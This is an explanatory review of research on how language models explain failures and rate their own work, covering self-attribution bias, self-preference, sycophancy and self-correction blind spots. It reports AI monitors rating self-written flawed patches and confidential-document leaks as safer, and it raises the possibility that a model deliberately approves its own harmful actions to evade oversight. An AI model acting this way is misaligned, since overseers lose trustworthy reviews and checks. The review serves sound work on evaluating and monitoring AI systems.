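# How language models judge their own responsibility: blame, self-favouring and sycophancy, and how each is measured

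## What it means for a model to favour itself, shift blame or please the user

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Developers increasingly run these models as agents, with tools to edit files or send email, and then ask them to explain what went wrong or check their own work. Self-favouring is a model's tendency to judge itself or its work more kindly than the evidence warrants. Sycophancy is a tendency to favour the user's views, wishes or self-image at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Researchers test for both in much the same way, by changing who appears to have done the work, or what the user appears to want, and keeping everything else fixed.

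Suppose a user asks a coding agent to stop a nightly report from hanging. The agent writes a patch that abandons any database query after five seconds, and the next test run ends in a timeout. The cause could be the code, because five seconds was too short; the instructions, because the user wanted a strict limit and never mentioned that some queries are slow; or the server, which had other jobs running that night. The log is consistent with all three. Later the user asks the same agent to rate the patch for correctness, from 0 to 10, before merging it. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in which, after a timeout, the agent that ran the code attributes the failure to the server, while the agent that reviews the code insists that the cause is a logic error.

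Explaining the timeout means saying what caused an outcome. Rating the patch means judging how good or risky an action was, regardless of its outcome, since a careless patch can still pass its tests. The user may also raise two other questions. If they share a patch from another model and ask which one to merge, the agent has to say whose output is better. If they say the original patch looks fine, the agent has to judge whether they are right. Each of these four questions has one characteristic bias, except the question of cause, which has two.

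| Question | Bias | Comparison that reveals it | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| What caused the outcome? | Actor-observer asymmetry | The same failure, explained once in the role of the agent that acted and once in the role of an onlooker | The actor names circumstances; the onlooker names the agent |
| What caused the outcome? | Self-serving bias | Explanations of successes against explanations of failures | Credit goes to the agent, blame to circumstances |
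| How good or risky was the action? | Self-attribution bias | The same action, rated once as the model's own and once as someone else's | The model's own action looks safer or more correct |
| Whose output is better? | Self-preference | The model's choices between its own outputs and others', against an independent measure of quality | Its own outputs win more often than they deserve |
| Is the user right? | Sycophancy | The same question with and without a sign of what the user thinks or wants | The answer moves towards the user and away from the evidence |

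Most of these comparisons show that an answer changed, but not which answer was wrong. If the agent rates its patch 8 when it is presented as its own work and 5 when it is presented as a stranger's, then apparent authorship affected the rating. Finding out which rating is more accurate requires a further check, such as a good set of tests.

Tests of self-preference need an outside check on the quality of the answers. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, point out that a model may favour its own outputs for benign reasons. A stronger model more reliably picks out the better answer, which will often be its own. Developers also build different standards into their models, so a model may favour answers that meet its own. Tests of self-attribution bias avoid this difficulty because the model rates the same action each time, so a difference in quality cannot explain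 a difference in the rating.

What caused a failure and whether the user is right are harder to separate, because the user is often one of the possible causes. When the agent says its own code caused the timeout, the answer may be accurate. It may also be a way to please the user, since the alternative was to say that the user's instructions were poor. A test that counts self-blame as honesty would give full marks to a model that apologises for everything. Each error in the table has a reverse: a model can take the blame for a slow server, mark its own work down, or contradict a user who is correct. The same comparisons detect these errors, but the difference has the opposite sign.

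### The human biases behind the tests

The vocabulary comes from social psychology. The textbook section *4.2 Inferring Cause and Effect in the Social World*, from Macmillan, reports that people who watched moving geometric shapes described them in terms of causes and intentions, as when a large triangle "chased" a small one out of a room. This led the psychologist Fritz Heider to propose that people organise the social world by cause and effect. He then listened to ordinary conversation and found people doing the same, and he called their explanations causal attributions.

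Attribution theory, which grew out of this work, sorts causes into internal ones (ability, effort, character) and external ones (other people, luck, circumstances). For a language model, an internal attribution places the cause in the agent, and an external one places it in the user, the tools, the data or another agent. Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory* summarises Jones and Davis's account, in which an observer can fairly trace an act to a person's character only if the person was able to perform it and knew its likely consequences. An act that looks accidental or forced should be explained by the situation. By that standard, it matters whether the coding agent could have found out how long the queries usually take.

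Jones and Nisbett (1971), in *The actor and the observer*, added the claim that people explain their own actions by the demands of the situation, while onlookers explain the same actions by the person's lasting traits. For example, a man who arrives late blames the traffic, but the colleague who waited for him thinks he is lazy.

The evidence for this asymmetry is much too weak to treat it as settled, as textbooks have long done. In 2006 the psychologist Bertram Malle published a meta-analysis that pooled 173 studies from 113 articles. *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) reports that the average effect size, *d*, was between −0.015 and 0.095, depending on the statistical model and the type of score. *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread) of the scores, and researchers conventionally call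 a *d* of 0.2 small. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive findings, brought the average to 0.

The average of zero partly hid effects that cancelled out. The predicted asymmetry held for negative events but reversed for positive ones. Together, these results look rather like self-serving bias, in which people lean towards circumstances when things go badly and towards themselves when things go well. The asymmetry also held when the event was hypothetical or when the study portrayed the actor as highly unusual, which Malle and colleagues read as signs of artefacts in the literature. The average effect was larger, at 0.32, in 20 studies that coded people's free explanations instead of collecting ratings on scales, and it was 0.42 in the 10 of those that examined only explanations among intimates.

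Malle and colleagues then ran six new studies using free explanations and found no evidence for the classic asymmetry there either. They did find other systematic differences between actors and observers. Their theory begins with whether people see a behaviour as intentional. A student who works all night because she wants to do well has a reason for what she does. If she is nervous because she wants to do well, her wish causes the nervousness, but she did not choose to be nervous. When people explain intentional acts, they decide whether to cite the agent's reasons or the background to those reasons, and dividing explanations into person and situation misses that decision. For unintended events, the theory largely keeps the old division into internal and external causes.

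The human evidence for the asymmetry is strongest for events that are both negative and unintended, like the failed patches used in tests on language models. The failures in Li and colleagues' benchmark are invented scenarios, however, which is also a weakness of the human evidence. The human studies give a reason to test models for the asymmetry, but little basis for predicting the result.

Self-serving bias is better established, though psychologists have argued for decades about its cause. *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias* (Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny, 2008) gives the example of drivers who blame accidents on the weather or other drivers but credit their own alertness for narrow escapes. The paper takes the term from a 1975 review by Miller and Ross, who were themselves sceptical. They found some evidence that people claim credit for success but only minimal evidence that people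 protect themselves after failure, and they saw no need to assume that people claim credit because they want to look good.

The sceptical argument also applies to machines. Forsyth and Schlenker (1977), in *Attributing the causes of group performance*, report a version by the psychologist Daryl Bem. Someone who expects to succeed at a task will reasonably attribute success to their own ability, since that was why they expected it, and will look for something unusual in the surroundings to explain a failure. Someone who expects to fail will do the opposite. On this account, the self-serving pattern results from high expectations rather than vanity. In support, Shepperd and colleagues cite evidence that people with low expectations show less of the bias and sometimes reverse it. They also cite evidence that motive matters. In one experiment, participants gave more self-serving explanations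 of a test result when the experimenters had described the test as well validated, which gave the result more bearing on their self-worth. Shepperd and colleagues conclude that expectation and motive work together, and that treating them as competing explanations was a false dichotomy.

Attribution theory concerns explanations, while Khullar and colleagues draw on two other human tendencies to discuss how one rates one's own work. In both, having done something distorts how people later judge it. Commitment bias leads people to put more into a failing course of action because they started it, and choice-supportive bias leads them to remember the option they chose as better than it was.

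### How a test makes work look like the model's own

A psychologist can have one person perform a task and another watch, but an experimenter working with a language model has to create the difference between performing and watching in text. A chat model receives a conversation as a sequence of turns. User turns contain what a person, or the program around the model, has sent, and assistant turns contain the model's replies. The system prompt comes before these turns and contains instructions from the developer, which can assign the model a role. The model usually keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so the signs that it wrote a piece of work are in the text: where the work appears in the conversation, what anyone says about it, and possibly a recognisable style.

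Li and colleagues show a model the same record of a failure twice and change only the system prompt. One prompt tells the model that it is the agent reflecting on its own failure, and the other tells it that it is an outside auditor. Each time, the model must choose between an internal and an external cause.

Khullar and colleagues vary where the patch appears in the conversation. In their baseline, it appears in a user turn in a fresh context (a new conversation without the history that produced the patch), and by default the model isn't told who wrote it. In the second condition, the patch appears in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating. This position implies that the model wrote the patch without stating it. Such implied authorship differs from an authorship label, which is a statement in the prompt that "you wrote this" or that another model did. In a third condition,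 the model writes the patch and rates it in the same reply.

The patch in the assistant turn does not have to come from the model. Programmers can often put text there themselves, such as a patch written by a human, and the model then continues the conversation as if it had written that text. This technique, called prefilling, is more limited with reasoning models, which produce a stretch of working before they answer. Khullar and colleagues could not prefill a patch into the same reply as the rating for these models, partly because the providers' interfaces did not allow it, and partly because the model's reasoning would then have been about a rating and not the patch above it.

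In ordinary use, the model that appears to have written a piece of work did write it, but prefilling can separate apparent from actual authorship. Researchers describe actual authorship with two terms from reinforcement learning, where a "policy" is the rule by which an agent selects its actions. A review is on-policy when the model reviews what it has just generated, and off-policy when it reviews fixed material from another source, even if that material sits in an assistant turn. Off-policy tests are easier to run and control, because every model reviews the same patches and the experimenter can choose patches with known faults. But an agent that checks its own work in daily use does so on-policy, so off-policy tests will miss some of the bias if it depends on actual authorship. Khullar and colleagues ran both kinds of test to find out whether it does.

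A model judge is a language model that scores or compares outputs, often for a benchmark and sometimes to decide whether an agent's action may go ahead. The judge can be the same model that produced the work, called a second time with different instructions. Whether that second call counts as a review of the model's own work depends on how the developer arranges the conversation turns.

### Outputs and motives

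In these tests, "self" and "blame" describe outputs. A model blames the server when it writes a sentence, or picks an option, that names the server as the cause. Calling a patch the model's own can mean that the same model generated it, that it appears in an assistant turn, or that it is labelled as the model's. A patch that a human programmer wrote and that was prefilled into an assistant turn is the model's own only because of where it appears.

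A model's bias is a difference between its outputs on two versions of a task. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 human biases, including self-serving bias. For each bias, it used control and treatment versions of a managerial decision, differing only in the part meant to elicit the bias. In its most common form, the score is (*a*₁ − *a*₂) divided by the larger of the two, where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the model's numerical answers and the sign is set so that a positive score means the expected bias. Answers of 6 and 3 give a score of 0.5. GPT-4o, then a leading model, averaged 0.59 for self-serving bias.

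As a control for chance, a dummy model chose its options at random. Its scores averaged about zero over many tests, as they should, but their absolute values averaged 0.54, more than those of any real model. A single pair of answers that differ in the expected direction is therefore very weak evidence of bias, and the differences have to tend in the same direction over many cases.

Even a consistent bias does not establish a motive. Bem argued that expectations can produce a self-serving pattern in people who have no wish to protect themselves. A model may also show such a pattern because it learned from human text in which engineers defend their code, or because its assigned role makes one sort of explanation more likely. Some researchers worry that a capable model could approve its own harmful actions on purpose, as part of a plan to evade oversight. Khullar and colleagues think the effect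 they found is unlikely to be deliberate, but they note that the consequence is similar, since in both cases a monitor rates an action more favourably because the action is its own.

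## Rating the same action as one's own and as someone else's

The basic test of self-attribution bias needs one model, one action and two ratings. The model rates the action once in a user turn of a fresh context, which gives *r*(baseline), and once in an assistant turn, which gives *r*(self). The effect for that action is

Δ = *r*(self) − *r*(baseline).

If the coding agent rates its patch 8 when the patch is labelled as its own work and 5 when it is labelled as a stranger's, Δ is +3. A positive Δ means that the model favours itself when the scale measures correctness, but on a scale of risk a negative Δ means this, because a model that favours itself rates its own action as less risky. The experimenter then averages Δ over many actions.

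The same model rates the same patch both times, so its general leniency cancels out, as does the effect of any bug it would miss in both positions. The prompts still differ slightly. Khullar and colleagues, for example, ask about "a proposed code patch" in the baseline and "the above patch" in the follow-up. To test the effect of wording, they tried three versions of the baseline, including some that asked the model to judge "objectively" or "fairly", and the ratings changed only slightly.

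### The actions and the models

Khullar and colleagues compared the baseline with the two formats that imply that the model wrote the patch. In the previous-turn format, the patch is in an earlier assistant turn, and in the same-turn format, the model writes and rates it in one reply. For the on-policy tests, they had the model produce an action, then copied it into a fresh user turn to get the baseline rating.

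The first set of actions came from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software. Khullar and colleagues chose bugs that a weaker model, LLaMA-70B, had failed to fix, so that many of the patches would be wrong. Each model wrote one patch per bug and rated its correctness out of 10. The tests supplied with each bug report then showed whether the patch worked.

In the second set, every patch contained a planted security flaw, so a lenient rating was always a mistake. The models rated the risk of each patch and decided whether to approve it. Khullar and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model had written the flaw, so the results measure how well models review such patches, not how often they write them.

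Two further sets covered agents that use a computer. One had 200 short scenarios. Half were phishing or scam emails, and the rest were fake technical support, malware pop-ups and legitimate notifications. The actions were fixed in advance, so the tests were off-policy. In the other set, a model handled a company's email under threat of replacement and could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Here the models rated actions they had taken themselves. Khullar and colleagues also ran simpler tests with stories about ethical dilemmas and multiple-choice questions.

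The paper reports ten models but names eleven: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic; Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google; and GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and two open-weight GPT-OSS models from OpenAI. Its ranking of the models on one task has ten entries and omits GPT-4o, which may explain the difference.

### Telling good patches from bad ones

If a model added two points to its rating of every patch it wrote, a developer could mostly correct for this by raising the approval threshold by two points. The harm is greater when bad patches gain more than good ones, because their ratings then overlap and no threshold separates them.

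A standard measure of this separation is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. A model that rates at random scores 0.5, and one that always rates the passing patch higher scores 1. Adding two points to every rating leaves AUROC unchanged, since the order stays the same.

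For models rating their own patches, Khullar and colleagues report these values:

| Format | AUROC | Wrongly ordered pairs out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.99 | about 1 |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | about 8 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | about 11 |

A model that reviewed its patch in the same reply rated the failing patch above the passing one about eleven times as often as it did in a fresh context. This happened because ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones when the model appeared to be their author.

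Suppose that passing patches average 8 at baseline and failing ones average 3. If implying that the model wrote the patches raises these averages to 8.5 and 6, the gap between them falls from 5 points to 2.5. A threshold of 5.5, which excluded the typical failing patch at baseline, would now let it through.

However, a score of 0.99 has almost no room to rise, so the fall alone might mean only that a follow-up question is a poor way to ask for a rating. Ruling this out requires a test with patches the model did not write.

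### Approvals and reversals on risky actions

A shift in ratings can change a model's decision to approve code. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch with a planted flaw when the context implied that the model had written it. Khullar and colleagues found the largest increases in approval in the previous-turn format, which resembles a user asking a coding agent to review its own work before merging it.

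In the email scenarios, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline, but at 0 when the disclosure was its own. A system that blocked actions rated above a certain risk would have stopped these disclosures in the baseline and allowed them when they were the model's own.

Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. This imbalance is some evidence of bias, but random errors would also produce more large falls than large rises, because in a set of mostly dangerous actions many more ratings start near 10 than near 0. The average shift is a better measure of bias.

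An earlier version of the work, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), gives such averages for 65 high-risk computer scenarios. After the experimenters made a model take an action such as clicking a phishing link, its average rating of the action's risk fell from 82 to 61 out of 100. The rating fell by 20.4 points in the previous-turn format (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 22.4) and by 15.6 points in the same-turn format. The paper's abstract describes the action as rated 20% less risky, but 20 points is about a quarter of 82.

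Two features of the computer-use tests make these numbers harder to interpret. In the baseline, the model rates an action it might take, while in the other formats it rates one it has already taken, so the timing changes along with the authorship. Khullar and colleagues also left out cases in which the model refused to accept that it had taken the action, or replaced it with a safer one. The model most clearly rejected the action in those cases, so leaving them out could make the average bias look larger.

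### Why fixed test sets can miss the bias

To separate the effect of the format from the effect of actual authorship, Khullar and colleagues had models rate their own and one another's patches. For each pair of rater and writer, they measured the average change in rating from baseline when the patch was moved into the assistant turn. Ratings rose mainly when models rated their own patches, and the increases for other pairs were mostly small or absent.

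If the baseline wording only made models stricter, the two formats would differ just as much for another model's patches. The difference mostly disappears for those patches, so Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own answers in some way.

This can also mislead developers when they test a monitor (a model that checks an agent's actions). They often collect a fixed set of patches with known results and place them in the assistant turn. Khullar and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.99 for such off-policy tests in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats. A developer would conclude that the monitor works as well in a follow-up question as in a fresh context, and might choose the follow-up because it is cheaper, since the provider can reuse computation from the conversation. Once the agent started reviewing its own patches, the monitor would rank many more pairs of patches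 wrongly, and the approval threshold chosen on the fixed set would be too lenient.

The off-policy figures need some care. According to the plot's caption, GPT-5 rated its own patches in the on-policy test, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the off-policy test. The comparison therefore changed the rater as well as whether the patches were the rater's own. Khullar and colleagues also write that they do not present same-turn results for off-policy data, which seems to contradict the 0.99 they report for that case. The grid is better evidence because each rater judges both its own patches and those of others.

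Bias did appear in some off-policy tests, most clearly in the computer-use scenarios, where risk ratings fell even though none of the models had chosen the actions. Khullar and colleagues also sometimes saw it in ratings of flawed code and of stories about ethical dilemmas. Fixed test sets therefore miss an unpredictable part of the bias, so a good result on one is weak evidence of how a model will judge its own work.

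The results for off-policy essays are hard to interpret because the written finding and the ranking seem to conflict. Khullar and colleagues write that models more often rated an essay as less harmful when it appeared to be their own. But their ranking for this task, which runs from +0.74 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to −2.42 for Gemma 3 27B, labels negative values as self-critical, and seven of the ten values are negative. The labels may be reversed, since a drop in rated harm would favour the model, or a few large shifts may have outweighed many small ones. Until this is settled, the ranking shouldn't be used to call one model more biased than another.

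Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated flawed code. The bias did not change consistently with longer reasoning, though it weakened in some cases. They suggest that the conversation may have become less on-policy in those cases, because the interface removes the model's earlier reasoning from the text it later sees.

### Favouring one's choice or the option on display

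Anchoring, a bias toward a value or answer that was just shown, can also raise a rating. A model with "B" in its previous turn may rate B more highly whether or not it would have chosen B.

Multiple-choice questions allow a control for anchoring. The model rates every option from 0 to 10, chooses one, and then rates them all again. The experimenters also place each of the other options in the assistant turn, as if the model had chosen it. Suppose the rating of the model's real choice, B, rises from 6 to 8. If the ratings of A, C and D each rise by two points when those options are presented as the model's choice, anchoring accounts for the whole increase. If they rise by only half a point, the remaining 1.5 points are specific to the model's own choice.

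In *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, correctness ratings in the same-turn format moved in favour of the chosen answer on 65.0% of questions and against it on 29.9%. Harm ratings in that format moved in its favour on 70.4% and against it on 21.9%. In the previous-turn format, the split for harm was much more even, with 48.0% in favour, 40.8% against and 15.2% unchanged. Those three percentages add up to 104, so at least one of them is wrong.

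The experimenters also used 1,000 invented questions that had no correct option. After answering, the models became highly confident in their answers, and this confidence cannot have come from finding the right one.

These percentages show that models rate an answer higher after choosing it, but on their own they don't establish how much of the increase is anchoring. They compare the chosen option's rating with its earlier one, while the control depends on comparing the chosen option with the other options when those are put in its place.

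### Errors that models correct only in the user's text

A model can also favour its own work by leaving a mistake uncorrected. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests this by putting the same wrong answer in either the user's turn or the assistant's. In one example, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3, and the model corrects the user. In the other version, the user only asks the question, and the model continues an assistant turn that already gives the answer as 3. It ends the reply without correcting the mistake.

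Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and measures it as

1 − (share of correct final answers when the error is the model's) / (share when the error is the user's).

If a model reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the error is in the user's turn, and in 28% when the error is in its own turn, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. Dividing by the model's accuracy on user errors is meant to exclude errors it could not have corrected anyway.

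The average blind spot across 14 open-source models was 64.5%. None reasoned at length before answering. Some, such as the Qwen3 models, had been trained to do so but were run with that mode switched off. The tests covered 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with inserted mistakes, and 448 harder problems with mistakes from real model solutions. The blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, both commercial models.

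Tsui traces the effect to training data. Many collections of example conversations contain polished answers and almost no cases of someone noticing and correcting a mistake. In several of these collections, the median example has no words such as "wait" or "however" that often introduce a correction. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the median example has 30 or more. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, without any training, reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Models that reasoned before answering had a small or negative blind spot.

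A difference in tasks may explain why Tsui's results on reasoning seem to conflict with Khullar and colleagues' finding that reasoning did not reduce the bias. Tsui measured whether a model corrects a mistake while it is still answering, which reasoning models learn to do. Khullar and colleagues asked for a verdict on a finished action. A model could be good at correcting itself mid-answer and still judge its finished actions too generously.

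The 64.5% is also weak evidence of how often models overlook their own mistakes in daily use, because Tsui inserted the errors. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The models had the knowledge to correct at least that share, but they may not have known the right answer for the rest.

Khullar and colleagues cite Tsui's work as direct evidence that attribution changes evaluation, but Tsui's claim is narrower. Moving the error from the user's turn to the assistant's changes both who appears to have written it and where it is in the conversation, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Tsui therefore attributes the effect to the conversational role and makes no claim about authorship. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) goes further, treating the role that carries the error as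 the main factor and the word "Wait" as incidental.

### Related tests and a null result

The closest independent support for Khullar and colleagues comes from *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). Models stated how confident they were in an answer that appeared either in the user's turn or in their own. They were more confident when the answer was in their own turn, under all three methods of estimating confidence. Their confidence was also less well calibrated, matching the actual share of correct answers less closely. According to the paper, sycophancy should have had the opposite effect, making models more confident in the user's answers.

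*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports a smaller effect on questions that a model had got wrong. The model gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. Because the two answers were different, the model may simply have favoured the one it already judged correct, regardless of authorship. This explanation doesn't work for Khullar and colleagues' results, where the model rates the same patch in both formats.

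Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found no sign that models were more likely to reject valid fixes to their own writing. They had models write texts under simple rules, such as using only capital letters, and kept 85 drafts that broke a rule. For each draft, they found an edit that a checking program confirmed as a fix. The model that wrote the draft accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a different model judged it in a fresh context. The models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the edits and the other models rejected 20.4%, a difference of −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7).

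This counts against a strong version of the claim, in which a model resists any correction of its own writing. It is weaker evidence against self-attribution bias, because the baseline came from a different model. Models rejected between 13.7% and 17.5% of corrections to their own writing, whatever the model family, while the outside models' rejection rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%. Guey and Bougault acknowledge that much of the variation reflects how strict the outside model was. They also estimate that the study could have missed an effect of up to about 13 points. Accepting a specific edit that fixes a clear fault may also be easier than noticing the fault without help.

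Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, found that reviews in a fresh context were not significantly better at catching planted errors than a single review in the original conversation, even though a fresh context is the obvious way to avoid the bias.

Khullar and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, and nobody appears to have directly repeated their experiment on models released in 2026. Their tasks were also short. An agent in daily use may take hundreds of steps, and its software may replace earlier parts of the conversation with a summary. Khullar and colleagues did not test how long tasks or summaries affect the bias. A summary could remove the text that the model recognises as its own, or it could make it more obvious who did the work.

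### Commitment as an explanation

Khullar and colleagues suggest that producing an action works like a commitment. They add that developers train models to behave as coherent agents, and that a model that keeps to its earlier position may rate its earlier work too favourably.

Other research partly supports this idea. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) cites earlier evidence that models misremember details in favour of an option they have chosen and treat its neutral features as advantages. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) tests whether a similar effect occurs only when the first answer is the model's own, and links the effect to a drive for self-consistency.

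However, commitment does not affect every decision. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) tested models for commitment bias in decisions about failing investments. Models that decided alone appeared more rational than people in this respect, but models became highly susceptible to the bias when the experimenters added social pressure or threatened their assigned identity. A request to rate a patch involves neither, so these results give little reason to expect a strong effect there.

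Commitment also does not explain why actual authorship matters so much. A patch that the experimenter has prefilled into the assistant turn looks as much like a past commitment as one that the model wrote, yet the bias is usually much weaker. Recognition of familiar text cannot be the whole explanation either, since the model could recognise its own patch equally well in the user's turn, where the bias is absent. In the coding tests, the bias was strongest when the model had written the text and the conversation also presented it as the model's own. Khullar and colleagues leave open what happens inside the model in that case.

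## What happens when the prompt names the author

Khullar and colleagues tested whether telling a model who wrote a patch is enough to change its rating. They put the patches with planted security flaws in a user turn and told the model that it had written the patch, that a different model had, or nothing about the author. For any given model, the average risk ratings under these prompts typically lay within half a point of each other on a 10-point scale. The ratings fell well below all of these averages when the conversation implied that the model had written the patch. They concluded that implied authorship drives the bias, and that stating authorship does not reliably produce it.

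Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They found that a few words about authorship raised or lowered scores for identical material in all ten models they tested.

### Judging choices instead of prose

Text carries its author's style, so a judge that favours its own essay may only be favouring familiar phrasing. Chae and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the judges no model-written text. They used a pool of 200 ready-made story constraints, each a one-sentence description of an event, a style, a character or a setting. Each model chose the 20 constraints it considered most useful for a single story, but the story was never written. Each model did this 30 times, for a total of 300 selections.

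The wording of a constraint is the same whichever model picks it, so only the choice can reveal the author. A simple classifier that compared each selection with the five most similar ones identified the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

The same ten models then judged all 300 selections without being told who had made them. They rated each from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (how much the constraints depend on one another) and "tellability" (whether the story has a point worth telling). Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score than the rest. The gaps ran from +1.09 for Kimi K2.6, which gave its own selections 4.88 and the rest 3.79, to −0.90 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. But nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best, so its high scores for them may have been accurate.

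To allow for this, Chae and colleagues fitted a statistical model of the form

score = β₀ + β_S × self + judge + selector + selection,

where "self" is 1 if the judge made the selection and 0 otherwise. The judge term absorbs how strict each judge is, the selector term absorbs how good each model's selections generally are, and the last term accounts for repeated ratings of the same selection. What remains, β_S, is the extra score a judge gives its own work.

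With all ten judges, β_S was +0.181. It fell to +0.003 when Chae and colleagues dropped Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores for every quality. Judges that use such a narrow range of scores can create a false sign of self-preference. If a model makes weak selections but rates everything about a 6, it will seem to favour itself because other judges give those selections lower scores.

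Chae and colleagues also kept all ten judges and let the self effect differ between them. The average was again +0.181, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.08 to +0.44, so it was not distinguishable from zero. The self effect varied a great deal between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41, so this result does not show that they were impartial. Some may well have favoured their own selections while others marked theirs down.

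### The same selections under two labels

For the labelled round, Chae and colleagues made 40 pairs for each judge, each matching one of the judge's own selections with one by another model. The judge's blind scores for the two had to be within 0.25 points on average and within one point on each quality. The judge then rated each selection individually, once with a sentence calling it "your own selection" and once with a sentence attributing it to "another language model", so each label was true for half of the selections.

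| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the average score by about 0.43 points. True authorship made almost no difference, mostly because Chae and colleagues had paired selections that the judge already rated about equally. A false label changed the score as much as a true one, which is the more informative result.

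One reason may be that models have little means of checking who the author is. *Style, Not Self* (2026) tested whether models could identify their own code. After adjustment for how readily each model claimed authorship, accuracy was between 49% and 58% in all 15 combinations of model and test set. This is hard to reconcile with Khullar and colleagues' suggestion that models recognise their own patches in some way. Both can be true if familiar material affects a model's ratings even though the model cannot identify it when asked.

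All ten judges scored selections higher when the prompt labelled them as the judge's own, by between 0.19 points (Llama 4 Maverick) and 0.65 (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B). Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had been the harshest on its own selections in the blind round, so a model that scores its own selections harshly when they are unlabelled can still give higher scores to selections labelled "your own".

Chae and colleagues then compared the labelled scores with the blind ones to see whether judges were raising scores for their own work or lowering them for other models' work. Six judges did both. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised scores for work labelled as their own and barely changed the rest, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labelled as another model's. Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both labels, but less under the self-label. Averaged over the ten judges, the self-label added about 0.15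 points and the other-label subtracted about 0.28, so roughly two thirds of the gap came from lower scores for work labelled as another model's.

This split is less certain than the gap itself. The two labelled prompts differ only in who they name, but both open with a sentence that the blind prompt lacks. Among other things, that sentence says the constraints were chosen as the most useful for a story, and this claim alone might raise or lower a score.

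### Whether the two results conflict

The measured effects differ less than the conclusions do. On a scale from 1 to 7, 0.43 is about 7% of the range, and half a point on Khullar and colleagues' scale is 5%. Chae and colleagues also repeated their labelled round with research proposals, after having a model outside the study rewrite all 90 in a uniform style. In that round, the self-label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a scale from 1 to 10, or about 2% of the range.

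| Material | How the prompt conveyed authorship | Change in rating | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story constraints (Chae and colleagues) | Label | 0.43 on 1–7 | 7% |
| Research proposals (Chae and colleagues) | Label | 0.20 on 1–10 | 2% |
| Flawed patches (Khullar and colleagues) | Label | typically up to 0.5 on 0–10 | up to 5% |
| Risky computer actions (*Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*) | Position in the conversation | 20.4 on 0–100 | 20% |

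Khullar and colleagues compared the effect of labels with an effect several times larger, so a half-point label effect looks negligible beside it. The last row is only a rough guide to the larger effect's size, because the tasks differ and that test also changed the timing of the action. Chae and colleagues had no such comparison and tested only whether the label effect was zero.

The studies also differ in what they could detect. Chae and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in every judge, which is hard to explain by chance. Khullar and colleagues report that the averages were close together, but not whether the "you wrote this" version regularly produced the lowest risk ratings, so there could still be a small, consistent bias of 2% or even 5% in their results. Their finding therefore limits the size of the label effect on flawed code, and "wording does not drive the bias"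 is a fair summary only if it means wording is not the main cause.

The task probably matters too. A judge can look for a planted security flaw, but nobody can prove that a set of story constraints deserves a 4 rather than a 5. In Chae and colleagues' results, the label moved originality scores by 0.53 points but coherence scores by only 0.29, and coherence depends partly on whether the constraints contradict each other. In the research proposals, the label raised ratings of novelty and excitement, had no clear effect on expected effectiveness, and slightly lowered feasibility. Tellability doesn't fit the pattern as well, since it is surely a matter of taste but moved by only 0.32 points.

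Two other tests also found small effects. In *The Quiet Bundling*, a post on the Free Systems newsletter, coding agents graded 25 Python snippets of varying quality, randomly attributed to Claude, Codex, a human programmer or nobody. The agents showed no meaningful sign of favouring code attributed to their own company. *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether Claude models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. The difference was under 0.2 points out of 10 for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, but larger for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

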